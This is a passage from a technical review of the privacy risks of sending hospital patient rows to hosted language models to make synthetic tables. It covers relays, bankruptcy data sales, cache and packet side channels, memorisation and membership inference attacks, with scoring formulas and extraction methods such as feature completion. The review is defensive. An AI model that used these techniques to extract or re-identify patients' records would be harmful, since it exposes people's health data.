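Some organisations send their prompts through an intermediary. OpenRouter, for example, offers models from many providers through a single account, and resellers offer access at a discount or in countries that the provider does not serve. A synthetic data vendor may also take rows through its own interface and pass them to a hosted model.

A relay can read the rows even when the connection is encrypted. The hospital's computer encrypts the request for the relay, which decrypts it, reads the address and encrypts it again for the provider. In between, the relay holds all 32 rows as plain text, and the hospital's agreement with OpenAI or Anthropic does not bind the relay. The relay may also choose which company runs the model, so one script could send different batches of patient records to different hosts.

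*Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) tested whether relays misuse this position. The researchers sent traffic through 28 paid relays and 400 free ones, and planted credentials for their own cloud accounts. For 17 of the relays, someone later used the credentials that had passed through them. Nine relays inserted malicious code into replies. Most of the 428 were cheap or free services that a hospital's purchasing department would be unlikely to approve, so these rates don't apply to established companies, but a student or researcher with a small budget might well use one of these services.

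Running the relay software in-house avoids sharing the rows with another company, but the software then needs protecting. In March 2026, attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM, a popular program for sending requests to different providers. These versions collected access keys and passwords from the computers they were installed on.

### A change of owner

A company that fails may sell its stored data to pay its creditors. Character.AI, a consumer service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Jones (2026) reported in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company offered its models, training datasets and users' private conversations for sale or licence.

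Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI users' chats. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reported over 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The chats came with users' profiles, IP addresses and, for flagged users, risk scores. Some chats were with characters that posed as therapists or doctors, and covered self-harm and eating disorders. Character.AI's privacy policy had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. The attorneys general argued that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data.

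Forty attorneys general had asked for nine conditions on user data earlier in the case, but the draft contract for the sale of Character.ai included none of them (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The eventual bidder's agreement depended on a court order that would allow users' chats to be transferred without their further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

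On 2 December, Character.AI named the winning bidder, a firm less than three weeks old, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). It promised to exclude the accounts and data of users under 18 from the sale, which met part of the objection. According to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026), the sale still needed a court hearing in December, so the buyer did not yet have the adults' chats.

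A hospital with a business contract would be better protected than Character.AI's users. Character.AI kept old chats because its users expected to return to them. An API provider on ordinary terms deletes its log after about a month, so a buyer would get only recent rows and any files that customers had forgotten to delete. The contract can also forbid the provider to transfer data without permission and require it to delete everything when the service ends. American hospitals can sign a business associate agreement, which requires a supplier to follow the health-privacy law HIPAA. OpenAI's June 2025 objection lists these agreements among its API features.

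The US Bankruptcy Code would protect the 64 patients less than Character.AI's users. It restricts sales of personal information that break the seller's privacy policy, but it covers only information that individuals gave the company to get something for personal, family or household use. The patients did not give the provider their information themselves, so they would depend on the hospital's contract and on health law. The hospital would also have to act quickly, since Character.AI went from bankruptcy filing to auction in seven weeks.

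### Response times and packet sizes

The last two paths are side channels, which reveal information through timing or size while the text itself stays secret.

One risk comes from prompt caches, which speed up the reply to a prompt that begins like a recent one. If customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess and judge from the speed of the reply whether someone else sent the same text. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) tested 17 providers by sending long prompts of random letters from one account, sending prompts with the same beginnings from another, and comparing the response times with those for new prompts. The tests detected caching at eight providers, seven of which, including OpenAI, shared a cache between customers. OpenAI's shared cache belonged to a model that turns text into numbers for search and cannot generate tables. After Gu and colleagues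 reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as giving each customer a separate cache.

Even a shared cache would be a poor way to find the TR19 row, because a cache matches text from the start of the prompt, and the rows come after the instructions, the dataset's name and the summary statistics. An attacker would have to reproduce all of that, then the whole record of the 34-year-old from LS6, before testing a guess about the 71-year-old, and someone who knew that much would probably already have the file.

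Under favourable conditions, an attacker may be able to reconstruct another user's prompt by guessing one token at a time. Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *I Know What You Asked*, on their own server, where users shared a cache. Separate caches for each account stop strangers from doing this, but a colleague on the hospital's account might still share its cache.

The second side channel comes from streaming, in which the provider sends each piece of a reply as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but anyone on the network, such as an internet provider, can still see the size and timing of each packet. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft's McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to use only packet sizes and timings to recognise conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. They used 100 wordings of the question and more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and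 tested 28 models. For many of the models, they estimated that an eavesdropper could pick out 5–20% of the target conversations without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on the topic.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply. Mistral and xAI also added protections. McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences: padding, grouping several tokens, and adding fake packets. Each weakened the attack but did not stop it completely.

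The packets in a streamed reply carry synthetic rows, while the hospital sends the real rows in a single encrypted request whose size suggests roughly how much text it contains. An eavesdropper might learn that the hospital was generating a medical table, or perhaps tell "survived" from "died" in a synthetic row by the length of the word, but neither would reveal what happened to the 71-year-old. The hospital can also turn streaming off, since a script that generates 1,000 rows doesn't need it.

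### Ranking the paths

The table lists the paths with the strongest evidence for API data first. "Demonstrated" means the event has happened or researchers have produced it on real services. "Plausible" means something similar has happened, usually with consumer chats.

| Path | Evidence for rows sent through an API | What others could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Court makes the provider keep rows for longer | Demonstrated at OpenAI in 2025 | Nothing, while the data stay with its legal and security team |
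| Relay misuses what it carries | Demonstrated with planted credentials, mostly on free services | Every row in the prompt |
| Provider leaks stored prompts | Plausible; DeepSeek exposed chat histories and OpenAI's bug exposed some first messages | Every row in the exposed logs or files |
| Court makes the provider hand rows over | Plausible; OpenAI had to produce consumer chats | Rows with some details removed, seen by lawyers and their experts |
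| New owner acquires stored rows | Plausible; the sale of Character.AI's consumer chats awaited approval in early December 2026 | Every row not yet deleted |
| Attacker times a shared cache | Cache sharing demonstrated; Gu and colleagues recovered no customer's rows | Whether a guess at the prompt's beginning is right |
| Eavesdropper measures packets | Topic detection demonstrated; recovery of a real row unobserved | The likely topic, and the rough size of the table |

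Leaks rank above court-ordered disclosure because they require no lawsuit and no protective order covers the leaked data. The two side channels have been measured most carefully but would reveal the least about a patient. A hospital with limited time would protect the 64 patients better by calling the provider's API directly and deleting its uploads than by focusing on packet sizes.

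## Tables that a model has memorised in training

Deleting an upload removes the provider's copy of the registry, but doesn't change a model that has already trained on the rows. If a model memorises a patient's row, that row could reach far more people than it would from a log, because anyone with an account can query the model, whereas an intruder or a court needs access to the provider's systems to read a log.

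*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) describes memorisation as a model encoding specific data points in its parameters, so that someone can retrieve them later. Training mostly leaves general patterns in the weights, such as higher death rates among older patients, but sometimes it also leaves an exact sequence of text.

Copying from the prompt differs from memorisation in training because, as Byun and colleagues point out, a model can repeat example rows token by token with no change to its weights. If the model repeats the TR19 row only because the hospital put it in the prompt, the next customer cannot retrieve it from the model. The copy remains only in the synthetic table and in whatever the provider stores. If the row is in the weights, the model could still produce it for another customer a year after the hospital closed its account.

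### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recite

Popular tables circulate online as plain text files, so they end up in training data like any other text. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised them, using four kinds of prompt:

- The header test gives the model the opening rows of the file and asks it to continue.
- Row completion gives it several consecutive rows from a random place and asks for the next one.
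- Feature completion gives it one row with a highly distinctive value missing and asks for that value.
- The first-token test asks only for the start of the next row, and compares the result with simple guessing.

Both models passed the header test on all six tables that were freely available before 2021. The other tests separated tables whose opening rows the models had memorised from tables they had memorised more or less whole. GPT-4's counts for six tables were:

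| Table | Whole rows GPT-4 completed | Distinctive values GPT-4 completed |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 125 of 136 | not tested |
| Wine (chemical analyses) | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 |
| Titanic (passengers) | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Diabetes (patients) | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult (US census incomes) | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| FICO (credit records) | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |

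These counts may overstate memorisation. Iris has many near-identical rows, so a model could complete some by prediction, and one of the FICO successes was a row of repeated −9s that occurs many times in the file. The diabetes result is much harder to explain in these ways, because the missing value was a score with three decimal places and GPT-4 supplied it correctly for 97% of the patients tested. The table is public and has no names, so the harm is small, but it is the same kind of table as the registry.

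Passing a memorisation test is strong evidence that the model has memorised at least part of a table, but failing is weak evidence that it hasn't, because the model may have memorised rows that the prompt didn't get it to reproduce.

Bordt and colleagues also measured how memorisation affects test scores. They gave GPT-4 twenty labelled examples and asked it to predict who survived the Titanic, and it was right 96% of the time. After they changed digits by about 1% and replaced names and other identifiers, its accuracy fell to 82%, close to the 79% of logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Across the five memorised tables in this experiment, altering the values and renaming the columns lowered accuracy by about six percentage points on average, and half of GPT-4's total loss came from the Titanic table. The same changes made no significant difference on tables the models had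 not memorised.

### Tests on newer models

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, repeated the four tests on six open-weight models. None completed a single row of Adult. On Iris, they completed between 1 and 182 rows out of 250, depending on the model. The researchers then tried an easier multiple-choice test, in which the model fills in a fifth of a row's values by choosing from five options. Most or all of the models tested beat random guessing on Adult, Iris, Titanic and a table of credit-card customers. None did on four other public tables, including the diabetes one.

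The researchers set a low threshold for calling a table contaminated. A model can beat random guessing by knowing which values are common in a column, and accuracy on the Titanic table stayed fairly high even when they redrew each column independently, which destroys the real rows. The test shows that a model has information about a table, which matters for benchmarks, but not that the model could reproduce any one person's row.

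Researchers have run fewer tests on closed models. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rows from every class of a table except one, then asked it to label rows from the missing class. A method that learns only from the rows it is given must score zero, and eight conventional methods did. Claude labelled almost all the rows correctly for Iris and a breast-cancer table, and most of them for two other tables. Garnelo and Czarnecki treat this as direct evidence of memorisation, though Claude might instead have recognised the dataset and worked out which label was missing. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o named the columns of a heart-disease table and also counts this as memorisation, but column names contain no information about individual patients.

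In *CoRTeC*, Nnona (2026) ran the original tests on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash. Given the column names of the Adult dataset and the first few characters of row 1, Gemini reproduced rows 2 to 25 exactly. When tested at random places in the file, it completed none of 25 rows. GPT-4 had shown the same pattern, probably because many tutorials print the start of the file.

### From a prompt to the weights

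The registry does not appear in tutorials. For a model to reproduce the TR19 row after it was sent in an API call, the provider must have permission to train on the row, include it in a training set, and train on it often enough for the model to memorise it. Someone must then find a prompt that makes the model output it.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on API data unless the customer agrees, so most business customers' rows are not used for training. The evidence for this is a contractual promise, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check it.

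People had to register to download the FICO table, and GPT-4 showed no sign of having memorised its rows. Bordt and colleagues suggest that registration may have kept the table out of the training data. But *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted benchmarks can enter training data indirectly, for instance after someone copies them into another dataset. Similarly, if a hospital publishes a synthetic table that repeats a real row, an AI company can collect that row from the web, even if the hospital refused to let the provider train on API data.

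Data repeated many times in training is much easier to extract from a model. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports attempts to recover email addresses from the Enron archive, a failed energy company's emails that are part of a public training set. The attack recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. The recovery rate barely changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply.

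A row sent once would therefore probably leave little trace, but generating synthetic data can involve sending the same row many times. EPIC, for instance, would send each deceased patient's row about 79 times. The comparison is rough, because email addresses are not table rows and companies can remove duplicates before training. But a filter that looks only for identical documents would miss the repeated rows, because every EPIC prompt contains a different mixture of rows.

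A model can also reproduce text that occurs only once in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined long passages that an open model called Comma had reproduced from its training data. With no prompt to steer the model, 18% of those passages began with text that occurred only once in the data. The chance that any particular one-off passage will be reproduced could still be tiny, because the 18% is a share of the passages that the model reproduced.

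The last step depends on what the person asking already knows. The neighbour who remembers the ambulance could use feature completion to pry, by typing the age, postcode district and admission date and asking the model to finish the row. The model could guess "died", but a laboratory value of 487.9 would be hard to explain unless it had memorised the row.

A failed attempt to extract a record doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised it. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) notes that text missing from a model's most likely answer may still appear if someone samples many answers. Later training can also make a record extractable. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) identified 177 email addresses that became extractable after further training on text that overlapped with them. When the researchers removed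 the overlapping text and retrained, all but ten stopped being extractable.

A hospital that uses feature completion to test whether a model has memorised its patients' records must send the provider every value except one in each row it tests. It should therefore run the test only with a provider it would trust with the whole row.

None of these studies traces a row from an API prompt into a model's weights, so nobody can quantify the overall risk of leakage by this route. For a business customer that has not agreed to let the provider train on its data, the provider's stored log of prompts is a more pressing concern.

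### Fine-tuning a hosted model on the registry

Fine-tuning removes most of these obstacles. The hospital gives permission, chooses the rows and usually has the service train on them several times. The main remaining protection is control over who can query the tuned model. The provider normally keeps it separate from its general model, so people with ordinary accounts cannot reach it, but hospital staff and anyone else the hospital gives access to can.

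How much the tuned model memorises depends partly on when training stops. *TRAP* (2026) reports that a model first learns what its examples have in common and then, if training continues, the details of each one. Training usually stops when predictions on held-back examples no longer improve. In the paper's easiest experiment, where the model could work out the sensitive numbers from a rule, it had memorised almost nothing by that point.

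The registry is a harder case because no rule gives a patient's laboratory value to one decimal place, so a model can reproduce it reliably only by storing it. The 12 patients who died also provide fewer shared patterns to learn from. Holding back enough rows to tell when to stop training would leave fewer than 64 patients to train on.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *HARMONIC*, tried to fine-tune a model without it memorising rows. For each real row, they put its five nearest neighbours from the table in the prompt and train the model to write the real row. Training scores the model only on the row it writes, so it gets no direct reward for reproducing the neighbours. The method also shuffles the columns and discards a training example if most of the neighbours have a different label from the target row.

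The idea is that the model learns how similar rows relate to one another and relies less on storing them. But the target is still a real patient's row, so training rewards the model for predicting that patient's exact values. Generation also brings back the risk of exposing real data in prompts, because each prompt contains five real rows. Each prompt yields one synthetic row, so making 1,000 rows for the registry would take at least 1,000 prompts, and each patient's data would be sent to the API about 78 times on average.

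Wang and colleagues report better privacy than existing methods, based partly on their own measure, the Data Leakage Test. It uses perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They describe the score as the perplexity of the real training rows minus that of the synthetic rows, so a high score means the model assigns lower probability to the real rows than to its own. But the formula they print is the perplexity of test rows minus that of the training rows, so a high score would be a sign of memorisation rather than of better privacy. Other researchers look for leakage in the synthetic rows themselves. *When Tables Leak* (2025), for example, compares rows as strings of text.

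### What this does to benchmarks

Researchers usually test synthetic data methods on public tables because they cannot share private ones. If the model has already memorised a table, the results may be weak evidence of how the method would handle a hospital's registry.

Outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) could check Tabula-8B, a model for predicting table values, because its developers had released the training data. That data contained all 753 rows of one test table, on women's employment, including the answers. Some column names differed, so a search for exact matches could have missed the rows. Eight of the model's ten best-scoring test tables had some form of contamination.

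The effect of contamination on scores is harder to measure. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) compared predictions on 24 established tables with predictions on eight released after October 2024. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. GPT-4o-mini, given no examples, scored 0.731 on the old tables and 0.664 on the new ones. TabPFN-3 Plus, a specialised predictor that is not a language model, also fell, from 0.736 to 0.693. The new tables may therefore be harder to predict, which would explain more than half of GPT-4o-mini's drop.

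Nnona gave Gemini only the column names of the Adult dataset and asked it to generate new records. About 70% of the rows it produced were exact copies from the public file, made up of about two dozen rows repeated many times. Classifiers trained on this output still came within 0.025 AUC of those trained on rows that language models had generated from statistics about the real data. Comparing the tables directly did reveal the problem, because the output badly misrepresented how income varied between groups.

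The privacy score was just as misleading. Nnona's attacks tried to distinguish people in the training data from people in a held-out set, and the strongest scored 0.012 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini had memorised people from both sets, so its copies barely helped the attacks tell them apart. The low score was consistent with this run leaking no private data, as Gemini had received none, but most of the rows in the table still described real people.

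Memorisation can also make a method appear to leak more than it does. When a model repeats a row from one of the public tables that Byun and colleagues put into prompts, it may be copying the row from the prompt or from its weights, and researchers can't tell which from the output alone. They can estimate how much comes from the weights by running the same prompt without the rows, or avoid the problem by using a table released after the model's training data ends.

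## Testing whether a real record can be detected in the synthetic table

Before a hospital gives its synthetic registry to a research partner, it can attack the table to see what the rows reveal about real patients. Researchers who use synthetic data often skip this step. In *Position*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) screened papers from three large machine-learning conferences and found that many of those using synthetic data mentioned privacy, but few supported their privacy claims with an attack or a formal guarantee. They also list a commercial vendor whose evidence was two security certificates, which cover how a company handles data rather than what its synthetic rows reveal.

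The usual test is a membership inference attack, which uses the synthetic table to guess whether a given person's record was among the real rows. It measures only what the synthetic table reveals, not the exposure from sending the real rows to the API.

### From a score to a decision

*Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an insurance company that uses a hospital's public synthetic cancer table to test whether a new applicant's record was in the real data. In the registry example, the applicant could be the 34-year-old from LS6, who survived. Suppose a medical report gives the insurer the applicant's age, postcode district, admission date and blood result, but not the diagnosis. Proof that the applicant was in the registry would reveal the diagnosis.

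The attack gives the applicant's record, *x\**, a score *f(x\*)*, which is higher the more the synthetic table looks as if that record helped to produce it. The insurer chooses a threshold γ and decides by the rule

$$\mathcal{A}(x^*) = \mathbb{1}\left[f(x^*) > \gamma\right],$$

where 1 means "was in the registry" and 0 means "was not".

If the insurer has only the synthetic table *S*, it can use the distance *d* from the applicant's record to the nearest synthetic row:

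$$f(x^*) = -\min_{s \in S} d(x^*, s).$$

Because of the minus sign, close matches get high scores. The score's weakness is that people with typical values also get high scores. The registry's average patient is 49 with a laboratory value of about 302, so a 50-year-old with a value of 305 may have close synthetic neighbours even if they were never in the registry.

An insurer can correct for this if it also has a reference sample *R*, real records from the same population that the hospital did not use. Its own customer files might serve. It then compares how densely the synthetic rows and the reference rows crowd around the applicant:

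$$f(x^*) = \frac{p_S(x^*)}{p_R(x^*)}.$$

A common kind of patient no longer scores high, because the reference sample also has many such records. An unusual patient scores high if the synthetic rows cluster near that patient's record and the reference rows don't. In Ward and colleagues' benchmark, the three attacks with the best average ranks all used a reference sample. With or without a reference sample, the insurer does not need to see the prompt or know which model wrote the rows.

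Researchers measure how well an attack works by running it on members, whose rows went into the generator, and on non-members from the same population. Without the non-members, they cannot tell a leak from a good imitation of the population. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) propose an attack that groups synthetic rows into clusters and takes the most central row of each. Their success rate is the share of these rows that fall within a set distance of any real record. A generator that had learned the population well without copying any real record could also score highly.

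### What a hit is worth

An attack's AUC is the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member, and 0.5 again means guessing. Because AUC averages over everyone, it can hide a few patients who are badly exposed. If an attack recognised one member in 20 with certainty and guessed about the rest, its AUC would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. That is almost the same as guessing, yet the attack would have identified about three of the registry's 64 patients with certainty.

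Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly labels, for example, 1% of non-members as members, then measure the share of members it correctly identifies. Random guessing would also identify 1% of members.

Suppose an attack flags 5% of members and 1% of non-members. Tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it flags 50 members and 10 non-members, so 83% of the people it flags were in the table. If an insurer runs it on the same 1,000 members mixed with 100,000 non-members, it still flags 50 members but also flags 1,000 non-members, so fewer than 5% of the people it flags were in the table.

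For any one person, a hit multiplies the odds of membership by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\text{odds after a hit} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}.$$

Here the ratio is 5. If an insurer tests all its customers, starting from odds of 1 to 100 for each, a hit raises the odds to only 5 to 100. If it already suspects one applicant and puts the chance at one in four, a hit raises the odds from 1 to 3 to 5 to 3, or a probability of 63%. The attack is therefore far more useful for checking a person already under suspicion than for finding patients in a large group.

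### Seven generators on 35 tables

The main evidence on whether rows in a prompt can be detected in the synthetic table comes from the July 2025 benchmark by Byun and colleagues. They took 35 public tables of between 500 and 100,000 rows, set aside a fifth of each, and drew 32, 64 or 128 rows from the rest. They repeated every draw with three random seeds, so a generator that could handle every table had 315 runs. Three of the seven generators, GPT-4o-mini, LLaMA 3.3 70B and TabPFN v2, were given the rows as context. TabPFN v2 is a smaller model, trained in advance on artificial tables, that fills in a new row one column at a time. They fitted the other four, CTGAN, TVAE, TabDiff and SMOTE, to the same rows.

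They ran 13 attacks from Ward and colleagues' software library on each synthetic table, some with a reference sample and some without. For each run, they kept the highest AUC any attack reached, and they averaged these worst cases.

| Generator | Mean worst-case AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Members caught at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.831 | 43.8% | 64.8% |
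| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 0.667 | 18.1% | 34.5% |
| TVAE | 0.627 | 6.1% | 24.4% |
| TabPFN v2 | 0.620 | 6.0% | 24.3% |
| TabDiff | 0.600 | 5.2% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.587 | 5.4% | 20.5% |
| CTGAN | 0.580 | 4.2% | 18.5% |

Byun and colleagues conclude that models prompted with real rows "consistently occupy the upper end of the privacy-risk spectrum", and count GPT-4o-mini among the most vulnerable. Their figures support this only for LLaMA. GPT-4o-mini had the second-lowest AUC of the seven generators, below TVAE and TabDiff. SMOTE, which sends no data anywhere, leaked by far the most.

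If the rates at 1% false positives held for the registry, an attacker could identify three or four of the 64 patients from GPT-4o-mini's rows, about 12 from LLaMA's and 28 from SMOTE's. If the attacker searched a pool with 100 times as many non-members as members, about 5% of the records flagged as members using GPT-4o-mini's table would be correct, 15% using LLaMA's and 30% using SMOTE's.

LLaMA's leakage also varied widely between tables. Its rate averaged 18.1% with a standard deviation of 26.4 points, so it leaked little on many tables and a great deal on some. *When Tables Leak* repeated the design with equal numbers of members and non-members. In its 20 worst LLaMA runs, a single attack that compares rows as text reached an average AUC of 0.97. A hospital cannot tell from the average rate how much its own table would leak, so it would have to test that table.

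Every generator except SMOTE leaked more when it had fewer real rows. When the number of rows fell from 128 to 32, the worst-case AUC rose from 0.563 to 0.617 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.587 to 0.668 for TVAE and from 0.625 to 0.713 for LLaMA. SMOTE stayed near 0.83 because it places new rows between real ones however many there are. Byun and colleagues say a model with fewer examples has to rely more on copying them. Small tables are the main reason for using a hosted model, so the output gives the least protection to the patients whose rows are most likely to be sent.

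The benchmark may understate the risk for a hospital that wants many rows. Byun and colleagues generated about as many synthetic rows as there were real ones, but a hospital that generates 1,000 rows from 64 patients would have nearly 16 times as many. Ward and colleagues found only a small effect when they doubled or tripled the size of the synthetic table. *When Tables Leak* reports a larger effect for a fine-tuned generator: the attack's AUC rose by up to 20 points when the synthetic table grew from the same size as the real table to ten times its size.

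### Chance results among the worst cases

Reporting the best of 13 attacks makes sense because an auditor who ran only one would often miss the worst leak. Ward and colleagues ran the same library on 48 public tables and nine generators, none of them a prompted language model. The most successful attack had the highest AUC on only about a quarter of the synthetic tables, and every attack had the highest AUC on some.

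However, taking the maximum also raises the score when nothing leaks. With 32 members and a few hundred non-members, the AUC of an attack that guesses at random typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.05. The best of 13 independent attacks of this kind would average about 0.59, or about 0.55 with 128 members. Real attacks resemble one another, so the true baseline without leakage is lower, but GPT-4o-mini's scores of 0.617 and 0.563 are not far above it. The baseline also falls as the number of rows grows, which accounts for part of the apparent benefit of larger samples.

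GPT-4o-mini does seem to leak some information. The text-comparing attack in *When Tables Leak* had an average AUC of 0.54 on GPT-4o-mini's output over 315 runs, and averaging the results of a single attack avoids this bias. The same attack also detected more leakage from smaller samples for all three models it was tested on, so the effect of sample size is not just an artefact. But the gap between GPT-4o-mini's 0.587 and CTGAN's 0.580 is too small to rank them.

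Chance may have inflated the most extreme rates that Ward and colleagues report. One of their nine generators, PATE-GAN, uses differential privacy with epsilon set to 1. If the software works correctly, no attack's true-positive rate can exceed about 2.7 times its false-positive rate, apart from a tiny allowance. At 1% false positives, the limit is therefore about 2.7%, yet the best attacks averaged 3.8%. On the ten tables that leaked most, they identified 19% of members with no false positives. Ward and colleagues interpret this as differential privacy failing in the worst cases. A software fault would explain the results, but so would picking the best of many attacks on the worst tables, especially where there are few non-members to test.

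The smallest tables in the benchmark of Byun and colleagues have about 100 rows set aside. With so few rows, a false-positive rate of 1% means about one person wrongly flagged, and a rate of 0.1%, which they also report, is indistinguishable from zero.

A real insurer would not know which attack was best for the table it had, so it would usually do worse than the maximum. But it might have a stronger, unpublished attack. An outsider could therefore do better or worse than the worst-case AUC.

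### Changing the prompt to leak less

Byun and colleagues also tested whether a user could reduce leakage by changing the prompt, at no cost and with no retraining. They tried three settings:

- The batch size is the number of rows handled in one call.
- The temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At 1.0, it follows its own probabilities, and near 0 it almost always takes the likeliest token.
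- The summary statistics could stay in the prompt or be left out.

They used only LLaMA, on the four tables where leakage was highest, and changed one setting at a time. The tables cover concrete strength, a ship's engines, solar flares and white wine, so none describes people. They scored rare rows separately, counting a value as rare if it fell in a category or numerical band holding at most 5% of the real rows.

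| Prompt | Worst-case AUC | AUC on rare rows | Similarity of columns | Similarity of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, temperature 1.0 | 0.814 | 0.979 | 0.380 | 0.232 |
| Batch of 10 rows | 0.702 | 0.740 | 0.340 | 0.036 |
| No summary statistics | 0.878 | 0.904 | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.860 | 0.392 | 0.258 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.811 | 0.842 | 0.364 | 0.222 |

The claims in the paper's abstract go beyond these figures. According to the abstract, worst-case AUC drops by up to 14 percentage points. The largest drop in the table is 11.2 points, from 0.814 to 0.702, which is a fall of 14 *per cent*. For rare rows, the abstract gives drops of 24 to 39 points, but the table shows 23.9 with the smaller batch and 13.7 with the lowest temperature, and no drop reaches 39. The abstract also states that the changes keep over 90% of the original fidelity. With the smaller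 batch, the similarity of columns fell to 89% of its default value and the similarity of correlations fell to 16%, so the synthetic data lost most of the relationships between columns that the default had captured.

Only reducing the batch size lowered the overall AUC by a useful amount, and even then LLaMA's output on these four tables leaked more than any generator except SMOTE did on average. Lowering the temperature made almost no difference overall. Byun and colleagues recommend combining a small batch, a low temperature and summary statistics, but they did not test the three together or test any of them on GPT-4o-mini.

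The advice on summary statistics is also less clear for the people most at risk. Leaving the statistics out raised the overall AUC by 6.4 points but lowered it for rare rows by 7.5. This may be because a range gives the two most extreme values exactly. The registry's prompt gives ages from 6 to 83 and would repeat that range in every batch, so the model would receive the youngest patient's age even in calls that did not include that child's row. Four tables are too few to settle the matter, but a hospital should not assume that including summary statistics protects everyone.

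### Why leakage fell

Byun and colleagues attribute most of the improvement from the smaller batch to the disappearance of rare values from the output, rather than to less copying. Membership attacks work best on unusual records, because a synthetic row close to an unusual record is unlikely to appear unless that record was in the table. If the model generates only typical rows, the attacks lose their best evidence. Byun and colleagues' plot of one column in the concrete table shows the generated values clustered in the middle of the range, with few at the ends, under both a small batch and a low temperature.

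The six-year-old in the registry would be harder to detect because the synthetic table might contain no children. Leaving children out protects the six-year-old but makes the table useless for studying the disease in children.

Their explanation of why small batches lose rare values is less convincing than the evidence that they do. They suggest that a rare combination is less likely to appear in a prompt with fewer rows. But in their main experiment every real row went into some prompt. If that was also true here, the six-year-old's row would have been one of ten in its prompt instead of one of 32.

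Pelusi and colleagues saw the same loss when they prompted their two models for samples of 10,000 card transactions. Fraud made up 0.58% of the real table, so each sample should have contained about 58 frauds. No sample contained any, regardless of the model or the number of examples, even though the prompt stated how common fraud was.

They also ran two membership attacks, and both performed at chance, with AUCs between 0.497 and 0.506 for prompted generation. This is weak evidence that prompted rows are safe. They report scores even for prompts with no real rows, so the "members" in their test cannot have been only the rows in the prompt.

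Even after the changes, rare rows remained easier to detect than average under every setting Byun and colleagues tried. Zhao and colleagues argue that synthetic data typically hides common records but leaves unusual ones exposed. A hospital that reports one average for all 64 patients could therefore miss the few who are most likely to be recognised.

### Whether closed models are safer

GPT-4o-mini leaked less than LLaMA in both studies, but this does not show that closed models are safer than open ones. Neither study tested any closed language model other than GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024.

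Keeping a model's weights secret wouldn't stop it from copying its prompt. *When Tables Leak* suggests that size explains the difference in leakage between LLaMA, which has 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini, which it estimates performs like a model with about seven billion. If that is right, a large closed model might leak as much as LLaMA or more. But size doesn't explain why TabPFN v2, which is small enough to run on a single graphics processor, leaked more than GPT-4o-mini, with an average AUC of 0.58 against 0.54.

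A better explanation may be that GPT-4o-mini exposed fewer members because it followed the examples less faithfully. Byun and colleagues found that generators whose rows resembled the real table more closely also tended to leak more, and Ward and colleagues found the same pattern among their nine generators. In *When Tables Leak*, classifiers trained on GPT-4o-mini's rows did worse on real data than those trained on rows from LLaMA or TabPFN v2. If this explanation is right, a better model would be expected to expose more members. Byun and colleagues also used structured outputs with GPT-4o-mini but not with LLaMA, and nobody has measured whether that matters.

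No published study appears to have run membership attacks on tables that a current closed model wrote from real rows in its prompt. The nearest work in 2026 addresses other questions:

- Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they sent it summary rules instead of rows, and they measured privacy by distance to real records and a re-identification score, with no membership attack.
- Nnona attacked tables from the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash that were based on column names or statistics, not on real rows in the prompt.
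- *Membership Disclosure Evaluation for Synthetic Clinical Text Generated by LLM* (2026) deals with examples in prompts that change from one call to the next, as EPIC's do, but the records are clinical notes rather than tables.
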